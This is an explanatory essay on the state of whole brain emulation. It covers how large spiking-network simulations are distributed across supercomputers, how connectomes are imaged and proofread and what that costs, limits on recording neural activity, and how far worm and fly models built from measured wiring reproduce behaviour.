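These programs divide the neurons among many processors and then repeat a short cycle. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, split it into four phases:

1. **Update.** Each processor advances its own neurons by a small step, often 0.1 milliseconds, and notes which ones fired.
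2. **Collocate.** It packs the identifying numbers of those neurons into a message.
3. **Communicate.** The processors exchange messages.
4. **Deliver.** Each processor looks up the synapses from the neurons that fired to its own neurons and adds their weights to those neurons' future input.

A spike takes time to travel, so it affects the receiving neuron at a later time step. Each neuron therefore has a row of memory slots, one for each coming time step. If a spike occurs at step 1,000 and the connection has a delay of 15 steps, the program adds the connection's weight to the receiving neuron's slot for step 1,015. At that step, the program reads the slot and clears it for reuse. Programmers call this a ring buffer.

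**Sending spikes.** The Jülich program sends each spike only to the processors that need it. Sending every spike to every processor would be simpler, but on a large machine most of the traffic would be useless. The program prepares tables that list, for each neuron, the processors where it has targets. Each of those processors keeps a stand-in for the neuron. When the neuron fires, its processor sends them a short message, and each one finds the stand-in and passes the spike along the stand-in's connections. Sender and receiver need matching tables, which they build separately by starting their random-number generators from the same value. Golosio and colleagues cut the time to construct the macaque network from 686 seconds to 56 by building these tables on the graphics processors themselves.

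CerebroSim runs as 294,912 separate processes, and each sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The messages average 357 bytes, whereas the machine's network reaches full speed with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. So the program sends spikes through intermediate stops, bundling those that share the same next stop. Each stop keeps the spikes addressed to it and bundles the rest again for the next leg.

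In CerebroSim, the average connection delay is about 76 time steps and the longest is 354, so most spikes can spend many steps in transit between processors without arriving late. At each step, the program first sends the spikes that have to leave immediately, then uses spare capacity to send others early, while the processors keep updating neurons. A spike that arrives early waits until it is due, so sending it early doesn't change the result. Together with the more selective sending, this scheme made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard broadcasting routines.

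**Avoiding write conflicts.** Each process also divides its work among threads, which run at the same time and share memory. Suppose a neuron's input is 5, and one thread has to add 2 while another has to add 3. Both read 5. One writes 7, and the other then overwrites it with 8, so the total is 8 instead of 10. The usual remedy is to make one thread wait for the other, but constant waiting is slow. CerebroSim instead assigns each receiving neuron to one thread. Each thread reads the full list of arriving spikes but processes only the synapses onto its own neurons, so two threads never write to the same memory location.

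**Compressing the index.** To deliver a spike, a process has to look up where it stores the synapses of the neuron that fired. An ordinary index has an entry for every neuron in the model. At four bytes per entry, an index of 86 billion neurons takes 344 gigabytes. Sixteen processes share the 576 gigabytes of memory on each LineShine node, so they couldn't each hold a full index. Almost all the entries would be empty, because a single process holds the targets of only a small fraction of the brain's neurons. CerebroSim therefore stores only the non-empty entries. In a test with 0.78% of the model's brain regions, this reduced memory use to 65% of the original amount.

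### Why the wiring can come from a random seed

CerebroSim can save even more memory by regenerating a neuron's synapses each time it fires instead of storing them. The program first calculates a starting value, or seed, from the neuron's identifying number and a few other values. It then feeds the seed to a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same seed. This produces the neuron's list of targets, weights and delays, which is the same every time the neuron fires. In the test mentioned above, this method cut memory use to 21.8% of the original.

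Izhikevich used this method to avoid the storage problem. Researchers at the University of Sussex later used it to run the macaque network on a single graphics card in a desktop computer. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* reports that the run took 35% less time than an earlier one on a supercomputer. The Fudan model doesn't store individual synapses either, according to Golosio and colleagues.

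The program can regenerate the synapses because the modellers never measured them individually. They specified the probability that neurons in one region connect to neurons in another, and the average and spread of the weights and delays. Any set of synapses drawn from those statistics is as good as any other, so the program can use one that a formula reproduces. No short seed would generate the wiring of a particular person's brain, so an emulation has to store it.

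Learning causes a similar problem. If activity changes a synapse's weight, the regenerated value is out of date, and the program has to store the new one. The method therefore suits generic networks that don't learn.

The LineShine nodes used for CerebroSim could probably hold a fixed copy of one person's brain wiring, though no one has measured that wiring. The 100 trillion synapses would need 0.8 petabytes, plus space for the index and the neurons, and the nodes have about 1.2 petabytes of fast memory and 9.4 petabytes of slower memory.

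### One percent of peak speed

LineShine became the world's fastest ranked supercomputer in June 2026. *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026) reports that it reached 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the ranking test, about 80% of its theoretical maximum. A CerebroSim simulation on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes sustained 2.444 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is about 1.1% of the nodes' combined theoretical peak of 2.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, based on about 120.6 trillion FLOP/s per node.

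The ranking test solves a huge system of equations, and its program can perform many operations on each number it fetches from memory. A brain model performs very few, so the processors spend much of their time waiting for data. Fugaku's mouse model does far more arithmetic per neuron, but its estimated 7.31 PFlop/s was still only about 1.5% of the theoretical peak of the nodes it used.

The low percentage counts only floating-point operations. It leaves out necessary work such as looking up synapses and passing messages, so the other 99% of the machine was not necessarily idle. But a machine's advertised speed is a poor guide to how fast it can run a brain model.

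Feng and colleagues also report 91% efficiency, which compares the full run with a smaller one on 144 nodes, where each node had the same amount of work. The program therefore loses little speed as the model and the machine grow together, but both runs reached only about 1% of the hardware's peak.

### Chips with memory beside each core

If waiting for memory is the main problem, one solution is to put the memory next to the processor cores. Graphcore, a British chip company, designed its IPU processor for AI this way. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own memory, which it can read equally quickly in any order.

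Schöfmann and colleagues used four of these chips to simulate a standard test network, which represents one square millimetre of cortex with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. It ran 22.7 times faster than real time, a real-time factor of 0.044 (seconds of computing per second simulated). The best factors they list for this network are 0.53 on ordinary processors and 0.27 on a graphics card. The previous record, 0.05, came from a system of 35 FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can rewire for one task. Changing the model can require redesigning the FPGA circuit, whereas recompiling the code for the IPU takes only seconds.

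Speed matters most for research on learning, because animals learn over hours and days. At the Fudan model's best real-time factor, simulating one day would take 65 days. Schöfmann and colleagues say that modellers would like to run networks a hundred times faster than real time.

Their result is weak evidence about simulating whole brains, however. The four chips were the fewest that could hold the test network. With the same number of synapses per chip, 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million chips. Adding chips also slowed the simulation, because the neurons need so little computation that the extra communication takes more time than the extra cores save. With eight chips, the same small network ran at most 15.6 times faster than real time. A larger network would have enough computation to use the extra cores, but it would also have more spikes to send between chips.

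Energy would be a problem too. The IPUs used about 13 billionths of a joule for each spike delivered to a synapse. At that rate, simulating one second of activity in a network with 100 trillion synapses, with each synapse receiving one spike on average, would take 1.3 million joules, compared with about 20 for a brain.

Neuromorphic chips take the idea further by building spikes and synapses into the hardware, which saves energy but restricts the models they can run. The German BrainScaleS-2 chip provides 256 synapses for each neuron circuit, while neurons in the test network have 3,880 on average, so the network would need more than 2,000 chips. SpiNNaker, a British design, was designed for time steps of one millisecond. When researchers first ran the test network on it with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, it ran 20 times slower than real time. They reached real time only by redistributing the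 work specifically for that model.

The largest neuromorphic machine so far may be Darwin Monkey, from Zhejiang University. Pereira (2025), in *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer*, reports that it simulates billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. Its makers claim more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses. Synapses account for most of the difficulty of simulating a brain, and by those figures Darwin Monkey has only about 50 per neuron, compared with one or two thousand in a human brain.

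### What the runs leave out

CerebroSim has no plasticity, so it can't learn. Feng and colleagues say there is too little biological evidence to set the parameters of plasticity across a whole brain. IBM's mouse-sized network of 2007 already included a simple rule for changing synapses based on spike timing, so computing power is not the only obstacle. It is much harder to determine whether such a rule matches what real synapses do.

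CerebroSim also lacks any person's measured wiring. The team divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks, used scans of grey matter to decide how many neurons to put in each, and used diffusion MRI, which tracks the movement of water along bundles of fibres, to estimate how strongly the blocks connect. There are at most about 400 million connections between blocks, but the model has 100 trillion synapses, or about 250,000 per connection, so statistical rules supply the rest of the wiring. Two people's scans would produce slightly different models, but the differences would contain practically nothing of what either person remembers. By the standard of the 2025 report on brain emulation, CerebroSim has enough neurons and runs on the right timescale, but it lacks the connectome required for even a minimal emulation.

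The mouse model on Fugaku is closer to biology in its neurons and its data, which cover 86 interconnected regions, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. But Tadashi Yamazaki, one of its builders, calls it "only the first step". It includes only the cortex, and its wiring also comes from atlases that combine many animals, so it doesn't reproduce any particular mouse.

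There is also little evidence that the activity in these models resembles a brain's. Feng and colleagues show the firing of 5,638 neurons from four blocks, in a normal state and in one meant to represent epilepsy. The epileptic version looks more irregular, which they consider consistent with the disease, but they don't compare it with recordings from patients. They acknowledge an "apparent mismatch" between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners measure. The Fudan team fitted its model to scanner signals and reported a close match for a brain at rest. This is weak evidence, because each point in a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, and many different networks could produce the same averages.

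Thomas Nowotny, a professor at the University of Sussex, told *New Scientist*, Tangermann's source, that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". On present evidence he is right. The number of neurons and synapses in a simulation is a measure of how large a network the computers and programs can handle, and almost no guide to how closely that network resembles a brain.

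Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich work, argues in the same article that large simulations are still worthwhile because "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". Shrinking a network means removing neurons or reducing the number of synapses per neuron, and either can change how the remaining neurons behave together. Researchers can use a full-sized network, even a randomly wired one, to check which results from smaller networks still hold. In *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the Allen Institute proposes using its mouse cortex model to study how seizures spread and to test ideas that until now required real brain tissue. To be useful for studying seizures, the model has to reproduce how they spread in a mouse, which researchers can check against recordings.

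## Can the necessary data be read out of a human brain?

The necessary data cannot yet be read out of a human brain. The largest map of human brain tissue that shows single synapses covers about one cubic millimetre, just under a millionth of a brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, only 104 of which had been fully checked when the map was released. Mapping methods are improving quickly, and no known physical limit rules out mapping a whole human brain after death. Recording the activity of all its neurons while the person is alive looks much harder.

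### How a connectome is made

Technicians first preserve the brain's structure by pumping chemicals through it as the animal dies. They then remove the brain, stain it with heavy metals that make cell membranes visible, and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope photographs each section. Software aligns the images, works out which pixels belong to which cell, and follows each cell from one section to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, a job known as proofreading.

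The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers usually want images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side. At 20 nanometres, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can split the traced neuron in two or join it to a neighbour. One lost section can break the trace of every neuron that passes through it.

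Laboratories routinely cut brains into slabs about a millimetre thick before slicing them more finely. Zanichelli and colleagues note that clean cuts get harder as brains get bigger. A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so it would need well over a hundred slabs, and many axons would cross dozens of the cuts.

### Electrons or light

Electron microscopes easily resolve the smallest parts of a neuron. The fastest ones scan with 91 beams and can record 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, or 100 to 200 million on average when downtime and sample changes are included. An advanced instrument costs $0.5 million to $10 million to set up and $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run.

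The main weakness of electron micrographs is that they show shapes but very few molecules. They give only limited evidence of whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, and they don't show which receptors the synapse has. Electrical synapses are also hard to find in them. A modeller needs this information to work out what each connection does.

An ordinary light microscope can't separate points less than about 250 nanometres apart, which is far too coarse to trace the brain's wiring. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, solves this by enlarging the tissue. Researchers embed it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart evenly. If the tissue grows sixteenfold in each dimension, two points that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for the microscope to distinguish them.

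In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this method, which they call LICONN, to trace all the neurons in a small block of mouse cortex. It resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and the tracing was about as accurate as with the best electron microscopy. They also attached fluorescent labels to particular proteins, so the same images showed which synapses were excitatory or inhibitory and where some of the electrical connections were.

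LICONN recorded about 17 million voxels a second on a standard and fairly cheap microscope, roughly a tenth of the average speed of a 91-beam electron microscope. Other light microscopes are much faster. One, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second and costs at most $250,000, but it resolves only 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth. Nobody has yet combined that speed with the resolution needed to trace wiring.

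### Barcodes and automatic proofreading

Proofreading is the most expensive part of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes up more than 95% of the cost of mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. Correcting just the local branches of one mouse pyramidal neuron, a large cortical cell with a long, fine axon, takes about 40 hours and costs about $400 at $10 an hour.

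The nonprofit research organisation E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its PRISM method, viruses carry the genes for 18 different proteins into the brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. Researchers expand the tissue fivefold and stain it repeatedly to see which proteins each neuron contains. The combination works as a barcode, so if tracing software loses a neuron at a damaged spot, it can find the same barcode on the other side, even hundreds of micrometres away. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single colour.

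Many neurons in a human brain would share a barcode, because any such scheme has far fewer barcodes than the brain has neurons, but few would share one with a neuron they connect to. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations. If a neuron connects to 5,000 others, the chance that at least one of them shares its barcode is 5,000 divided by 34 million, or about 0.015%. That would affect about 12 million of 80 billion neurons, close to the 10 million that Zanichelli and colleagues calculate, and the positions of the cells would help to resolve many of these cases.

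Getting the barcodes into the cells is a bigger problem. A good virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. The neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would have to receive the virus before death.

Google Research's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, improves the software instead. It generates many ways of joining the fragments of a neuron, and a second model that processes a larger area identifies which result has a plausible shape. Its developers report that it makes proofreading 84 times faster. They tested it on high-quality electron microscope images and published the result as a preprint, so other groups still need to show that it works as well on other data.

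### What has been mapped, and what it cost

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Largest map at the level of synapses | State of proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | Complete |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, over 50 million synapses | Complete, after 33 person-years |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged and traced by software | In progress |
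| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | About 1,700 axons |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 16,000 cells, 150 million synapses | 104 cells in the first release |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues traced the first worm connectome by hand and published it in 1986. A fly connectome followed almost forty years later. Researchers have since also mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain about 166,000 neurons. These maps have let modellers base simulations on measured wiring.

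Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 (in 2025 dollars) for the first worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. But both figures are for small animals, and a mammal's neurons are larger, more branched and harder to trace.

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for proofreading, according to an Asimov Press essay. In the same essay, Max Schons argues that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER now make it possible in about five years for $100 million.

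PATHFINDER's speed accounts for most of the difference. Schons says it can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of human work, and the improvement is 84-fold, the earlier rate was 800 cubic micrometres per hour. At that rate, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would have taken 625 million hours, or about $6 billion at $10 an hour, which is close to the lower end of Wellcome's range. At the new rate, it would take 7.4 million hours and cost $74 million.

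Imaging at LICONN's speed also looks feasible for a mouse. The team imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours, so 75 such microscopes would take five years to image a whole mouse brain. But the $100 million estimate depends on combining methods that different groups have tested separately. LICONN and PRISM were tested on volumes of 0.01 cubic millimetres or less, and PATHFINDER's reported speed is for electron microscope images, while the plan uses light microscopy. The estimate is a reasonable target, but it doesn't yet show what a project would cost.

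Current mouse projects are still far from mapping a whole brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health started a $150 million programme to develop the tools. A team led by Harvard, with Google among its partners, set out to map 10 cubic millimetres of hippocampus, about 2% of the brain. Changes in the institutes' funding priorities seem to have affected this work in early 2025, but by September the technical work appeared to be continuing without their support. The Allen Institute has a separate five-year project to image up to 10 cubic millimetres with two 91-beam microscopes. In May 2026, it still described the achievement in mice as a wiring diagram of part of the visual cortex.

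### Scaling up to a human brain

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ cubic nanometres. A voxel 10 nanometres wide has a volume of 1,000 cubic nanometres, and one 20 nanometres wide, 8,000. The number of voxels is the brain's volume divided by the volume of one voxel, and the other figures are calculated from that number.

| | Voxels of 20 nm | Voxels of 10 nm |
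|---|---|---|
| Number of voxels | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Raw images, at 2 bytes per voxel | 300 exabytes | 2,400 exabytes |
| After 128-fold compression | 2.3 exabytes | 19 exabytes |
| Scanning time for one microscope, at 200 million voxels a second | 24,000 years | 190,000 years |
| Running cost, at $1,000 an hour | $0.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

With 1.5 × 10²⁰ pixels, one could photograph the entire surface of the Earth at a resolution of about two millimetres.

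Zanichelli and colleagues cite a forecast of about 16,000 exabytes (16 million petabytes) for the world's total storage capacity in 2025. Uncompressed images of the brain at 10 nanometres would fill about 15% of that. Compression makes storage manageable, since researchers have already shrunk electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. Moving the data wouldn't be a fundamental obstacle either. Scanning the brain in a year at 10 nanometres would produce about 600 trillion bits a second before compression, and Google has reported networks inside its data centres that carry about twenty times as much.

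Scanning is a more serious problem, though it is easy to divide among machines. To finish in ten years, a project would need about 2,400 of today's fastest electron microscopes at 20 nanometres, or 19,000 at 10. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the required facilities to modern semiconductor factories. Allowing a decade isn't unreasonable, because fixed tissue can be stored that long.

Proofreading is a bigger obstacle. Experts took more than 3.5 hours to correct each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement carried over in full, the job would still take 1.8 million person-years and cost about $36 billion at $10 an hour.

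The 3.5-hour figure is probably too low for a large cortical neuron in a complete brain. The human sample was a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick, so people had to trace most long axons only a short distance before they left it. But most human neurons are in the cerebellum, and the great majority of those are small cells with few branches, which should be easier to trace. Either way, people can't do this work by hand, so a human connectome requires software accurate enough that people only need to check samples of its output.

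### Why not scan a living brain?

Microscopes can pick out some individual synapses in living animals, but mapping a brain's complete wiring requires dead tissue, which researchers must slice, expand or expose to a damaging dose of radiation. Scanners that are safe for living people are much too coarse for this. Functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, typically produces one value for a block of tissue a millimetre or more across. The human sample described above, which was about that size, contained 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

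Visible light scatters in brain tissue. Even with infrared lasers, microscopes cannot resolve single cells deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, which excludes most of a mouse's brain and nearly all of a human's. X-rays go much deeper, but finer resolution requires a higher dose, which damages the tissue. One team has resolved individual synapses with X-rays, in a frozen sample embedded in radiation-resistant resin.

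SYNAPSE, a collaboration of Asian and Australian X-ray facilities, plans to image an entire dead human brain at 300 nanometres, in sections 2 to 3 millimetres thick. It has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, and at that rate a whole brain would take a little over two years. The images will show where cells are and where the long fibres run, but not the synapses. A scan at 10 nanometres would have 27,000 times as many voxels.

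### How much activity can be recorded?

Modellers need recordings of living neurons as well as the wiring, to set the parameters that anatomy doesn't determine and to check whether the finished model behaves like the original. To get both from the same brain, they have to make the recordings first. For the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in 14 sessions of 80 minutes while the mouse watched videos, and then sliced the tissue.

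No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing single cells and single spikes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about half of a worm's neurons and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. Most of these recordings use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. The glow changes slowly, and the microscopes that cover nearly the whole zebrafish brain take only one to four images a second, whereas a spike lasts a millisecond or two.

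In fruit flies, microscopes have imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each voxel was 10 micrometres deep, which is deeper than a typical neuron's cell body (2 to 6 micrometres across). In mice, the record is about a million neurons on the surface of the cortex, a little over 1% of the brain, at two images a second. Newer proteins that respond directly to voltage can reveal single spikes, but in mice they have been limited to about 300 neurons at a time.

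The light-based methods require genetically altering neurons and getting light to them, so researchers can't currently use them in people and use electrodes instead. During brain surgery, one thin probe has recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. That is about a billionth of the neurons in a human brain. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes and can stay in for everyday use. Using many more electrodes would do much more damage to the surrounding tissue.

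Researchers also can't identify a brain's connection strengths from passive recordings alone, because different sets of strengths can produce the same activity. The best way to tell them apart is to stimulate one neuron and see how others respond. Researchers can do this with light in animals, but the magnetic pulses and implanted electrodes used in living people affect large groups of neurons at once.

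Zanichelli and colleagues propose a plan for mammals that doesn't require complete recordings of neural activity. Researchers would collect data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same small animals, learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and then apply that knowledge to a scan of a larger brain. They have to test this approach in animals where they can measure both structure and activity, because mapping more human tissue won't show whether it works.

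### Measuring the measurements

In September 2026, a group led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick published a review of "digital twin brains" in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* describes a digital twin as a model of one specific person's brain that keeps changing as new measurements come in. The review introduces a "measurement-defined emulation scale", which judges how faithful such a model can be by how fine the measurements are, how much of the brain they cover, and whether they can be updated. The number of neurons in the model does not determine its place on the scale.

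A fly model built on a real connectome could therefore rank above the largest simulations, whose wiring is statistical. The scale also shows a tradeoff between the two main ways of getting data. A destructive scan could score very well on detail and coverage, but it could never be updated because the original brain would be gone. MRI can follow a living person for years, but it shows almost nothing as small as a synapse.

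Zhang and her colleagues consider a full synaptic map of a human brain far beyond what is technically and economically feasible today. According to the University of Warwick's *WMG academic leads review on digital twin brains* (2026), they would instead combine electron microscopy of small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits, and MRI of the whole brain. A twin built this way might predict how a patient's seizures spread or how a treatment would work. It would not emulate the patient, because the individual connections and their weights would still be estimated from statistics.

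### Dates and budgets

According to the Allen Institute's May 2026 article, scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish within three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Schons also expects a human emulation within a few decades. Both forecasts come from people who work on the subject and want more funding for it. Both depend on researchers learning to infer how neurons behave from their structure, which nobody has yet demonstrated for a whole brain of any size.

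The nearest thing to a schedule for a mouse is Schons's estimate that the connectome alone would take five years and cost $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and billions of dollars. They think a successful mouse emulation would probably be what persuades funders to pay for a human one, so a delay with the mouse would also delay the human emulation.

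*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the same research, uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. That allows about $14 per neuron for the mouse and $1.16 for the human. The summary projects that costs will fall a hundredfold, to about $1 per neuron, by 2030. The previous drop, from $16,500 to $100, took almost forty years. AI could make tracing and proofreading that much cheaper, but imaging has to get cheaper as well. At today's lowest running cost for electron microscopes, scanning a human brain at 20 nanometres would cost about $200 billion, twice the entire budget.

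*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the forecasting literature, gives a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064 and attributes the figure to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. The figure deserves little weight as a current forecast because the roadmap's dates mostly show when enough computing power would become affordable, and the roadmap predates both expansion microscopy and software that could trace neurons well.

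## Would a complete wiring diagram be enough to make the simulation work?

A wiring diagram is not enough. Simulations built from the measured wiring of small animals reproduce some reflexes, but none has reproduced an animal's full behaviour. The diagram leaves out how each neuron responds to its input, most of what determines a synapse's strength, and how both change over time. Complete diagrams exist for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, so researchers can test how much these omissions matter in those animals before anyone tries to simulate a human brain.

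### Forty years with the worm's wiring

Biologists had mapped the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm C. elegans by 1986. An ordinary computer could run a model of those neurons, but there is still no faithful emulation of the worm.

The 1986 map combines sections from five worms and shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. It doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, or how strongly. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, so a modeller has to know how much transmitter each one releases at each voltage. Researchers have to cut the worm open and attach an electrode to a cell to measure its electrical properties directly, and they have done this for only a small part of the nervous system.

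Some of the worm's signals don't pass through synapses. Its neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift to other neurons and act on receptors there. The worm's genes encode more than 300 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to stimulate single neurons and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in the head. Signals often spread differently than expected from the wiring, and many fast effects depended on neurons releasing the packages that carry neuropeptides.

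The most complete worm model so far is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It represents 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The neurons control a simulated body with 96 muscles, and what the body senses feeds back into the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does.

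The correlations between the model's neurons also resemble those in recordings, with a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. But Zhao and colleagues adjusted the synapses until the network reproduced recorded activity, so the match is a weak test of the model. They checked only five neurons against electrode recordings and inferred the properties of the rest from similar cells. The model produces only one behaviour, lacks more than half of the worm's neurons and includes no neuropeptides.

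### Two ways to run a fly's brain

Fly modellers had a better start because software can often identify a neuron's transmitter from electron microscope images, and the transmitter usually indicates whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used these predictions to turn a map of a fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, into a network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same properties and calculated the strength of each connection with a simple formula:

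strength = ± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

A connection's sign is negative if the sending neuron is inhibitory. A resting neuron fires when its voltage rises by 7 millivolts. By the model's equations, this takes about 160 excitatory synapses active at once, because the input fades before the voltage fully responds.

The modelers tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, which they set so that sugar would drive the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. The model then predicted which other neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions, according to *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026).

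Lappalainen and colleagues, also in 2024, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. They took the wiring between 64 cell types from the connectome, treated the properties of the neurons and synapses as unknown, and trained those properties until the network performed a visual task well. The trained network predicted how real cells respond to moving images.

The task supplied information that the wiring diagram lacked. This approach works when researchers know what a circuit is for, as they do in motion vision, but nobody could write down such a task for a whole human brain.

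### Flies with bodies

Neither of these models had a body. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues simulated a fly that walked and flew realistically, but they used trained controllers instead of a connectome. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

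The technical account that followed, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The company connected the 2024 brain and vision models to an existing physics model of the fly's body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model and reads a few of its descending neurons, which carry commands towards the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron the program reads should affect, for example, turning or forward speed. Existing controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. The visual signals hardly affected the fly's behaviour, and Eon calls them "somewhat 'decorative'".

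Bing Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with what her team calls a digital sphinx. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically with a worm's brain, so realistic walking is almost no evidence that a model's brain works like a fly's. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body the way Eon did it might produce a walking fly. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, agreed that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

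*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* lists evidence that would have made Eon's claim more credible, such as the activity pattern a fly's brain uses to track its heading. Eon's model also lacks the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The sphinx also raises doubts about *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the connectome into the structure of a body controller. If training can make a worm's wiring move a fly's legs, good movement can't show that the fly's wiring was necessary.

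Minnick and colleagues did no training. They took a map of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 cells, kept Shiu's parameters unchanged, and tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know. They defined success for each pathway in advance and repeated the test on a network with shuffled connections. Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar on the mouthparts drove the feeding neuron, and a bitter taste suppressed that response. Four worked only in part or under special conditions, and four failed. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least 2% of the synapses onto its target, although that threshold depends on the strength the model assigns to each synapse.

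They then placed the network in a simulated body and let it search for odours behind walls. The fly reached 95% of 32 sources with the real wiring and 18% with rewired connections. When Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *The cyborg fly*, the apparent evidence that the fly's wiring can navigate weakened, because the turning came from a hand-written rule that compared the smell on the fly's left and right. The network contributed only the valence, a single number that set how strongly the odour attracted or repelled the fly.

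| Average number of sources reached in the rebuilt experiment, out of 32 | Real wiring | Shuffled wiring | Smell-learning centre disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network supplies the valence | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Valence fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

Once the valence was fixed, the shuffled network navigated as well as the real one. With the rule switched off, the real network reached 1.9 sources, no better than a random walk. Minnick and colleagues had themselves restored approach by fixing the valence in a smaller arena. They concede that their results don't show that the connectome computes the turn.

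Muñoz Arias also simulated the whole nervous systems of a female and a male fly. The wiring drove feeding, made a leg resist a push and, in the male, signalled a take-off when a dark disc loomed. It didn't hold the body upright, coordinate six legs or stabilise flight. Those tasks needed engineered controllers, which the connectome could steer. The wiring may have failed at them because synapse counts are poor measures of synaptic strength, because the models omit neuromodulators and most electrical synapses, or because the simulated body's mechanics are wrong.

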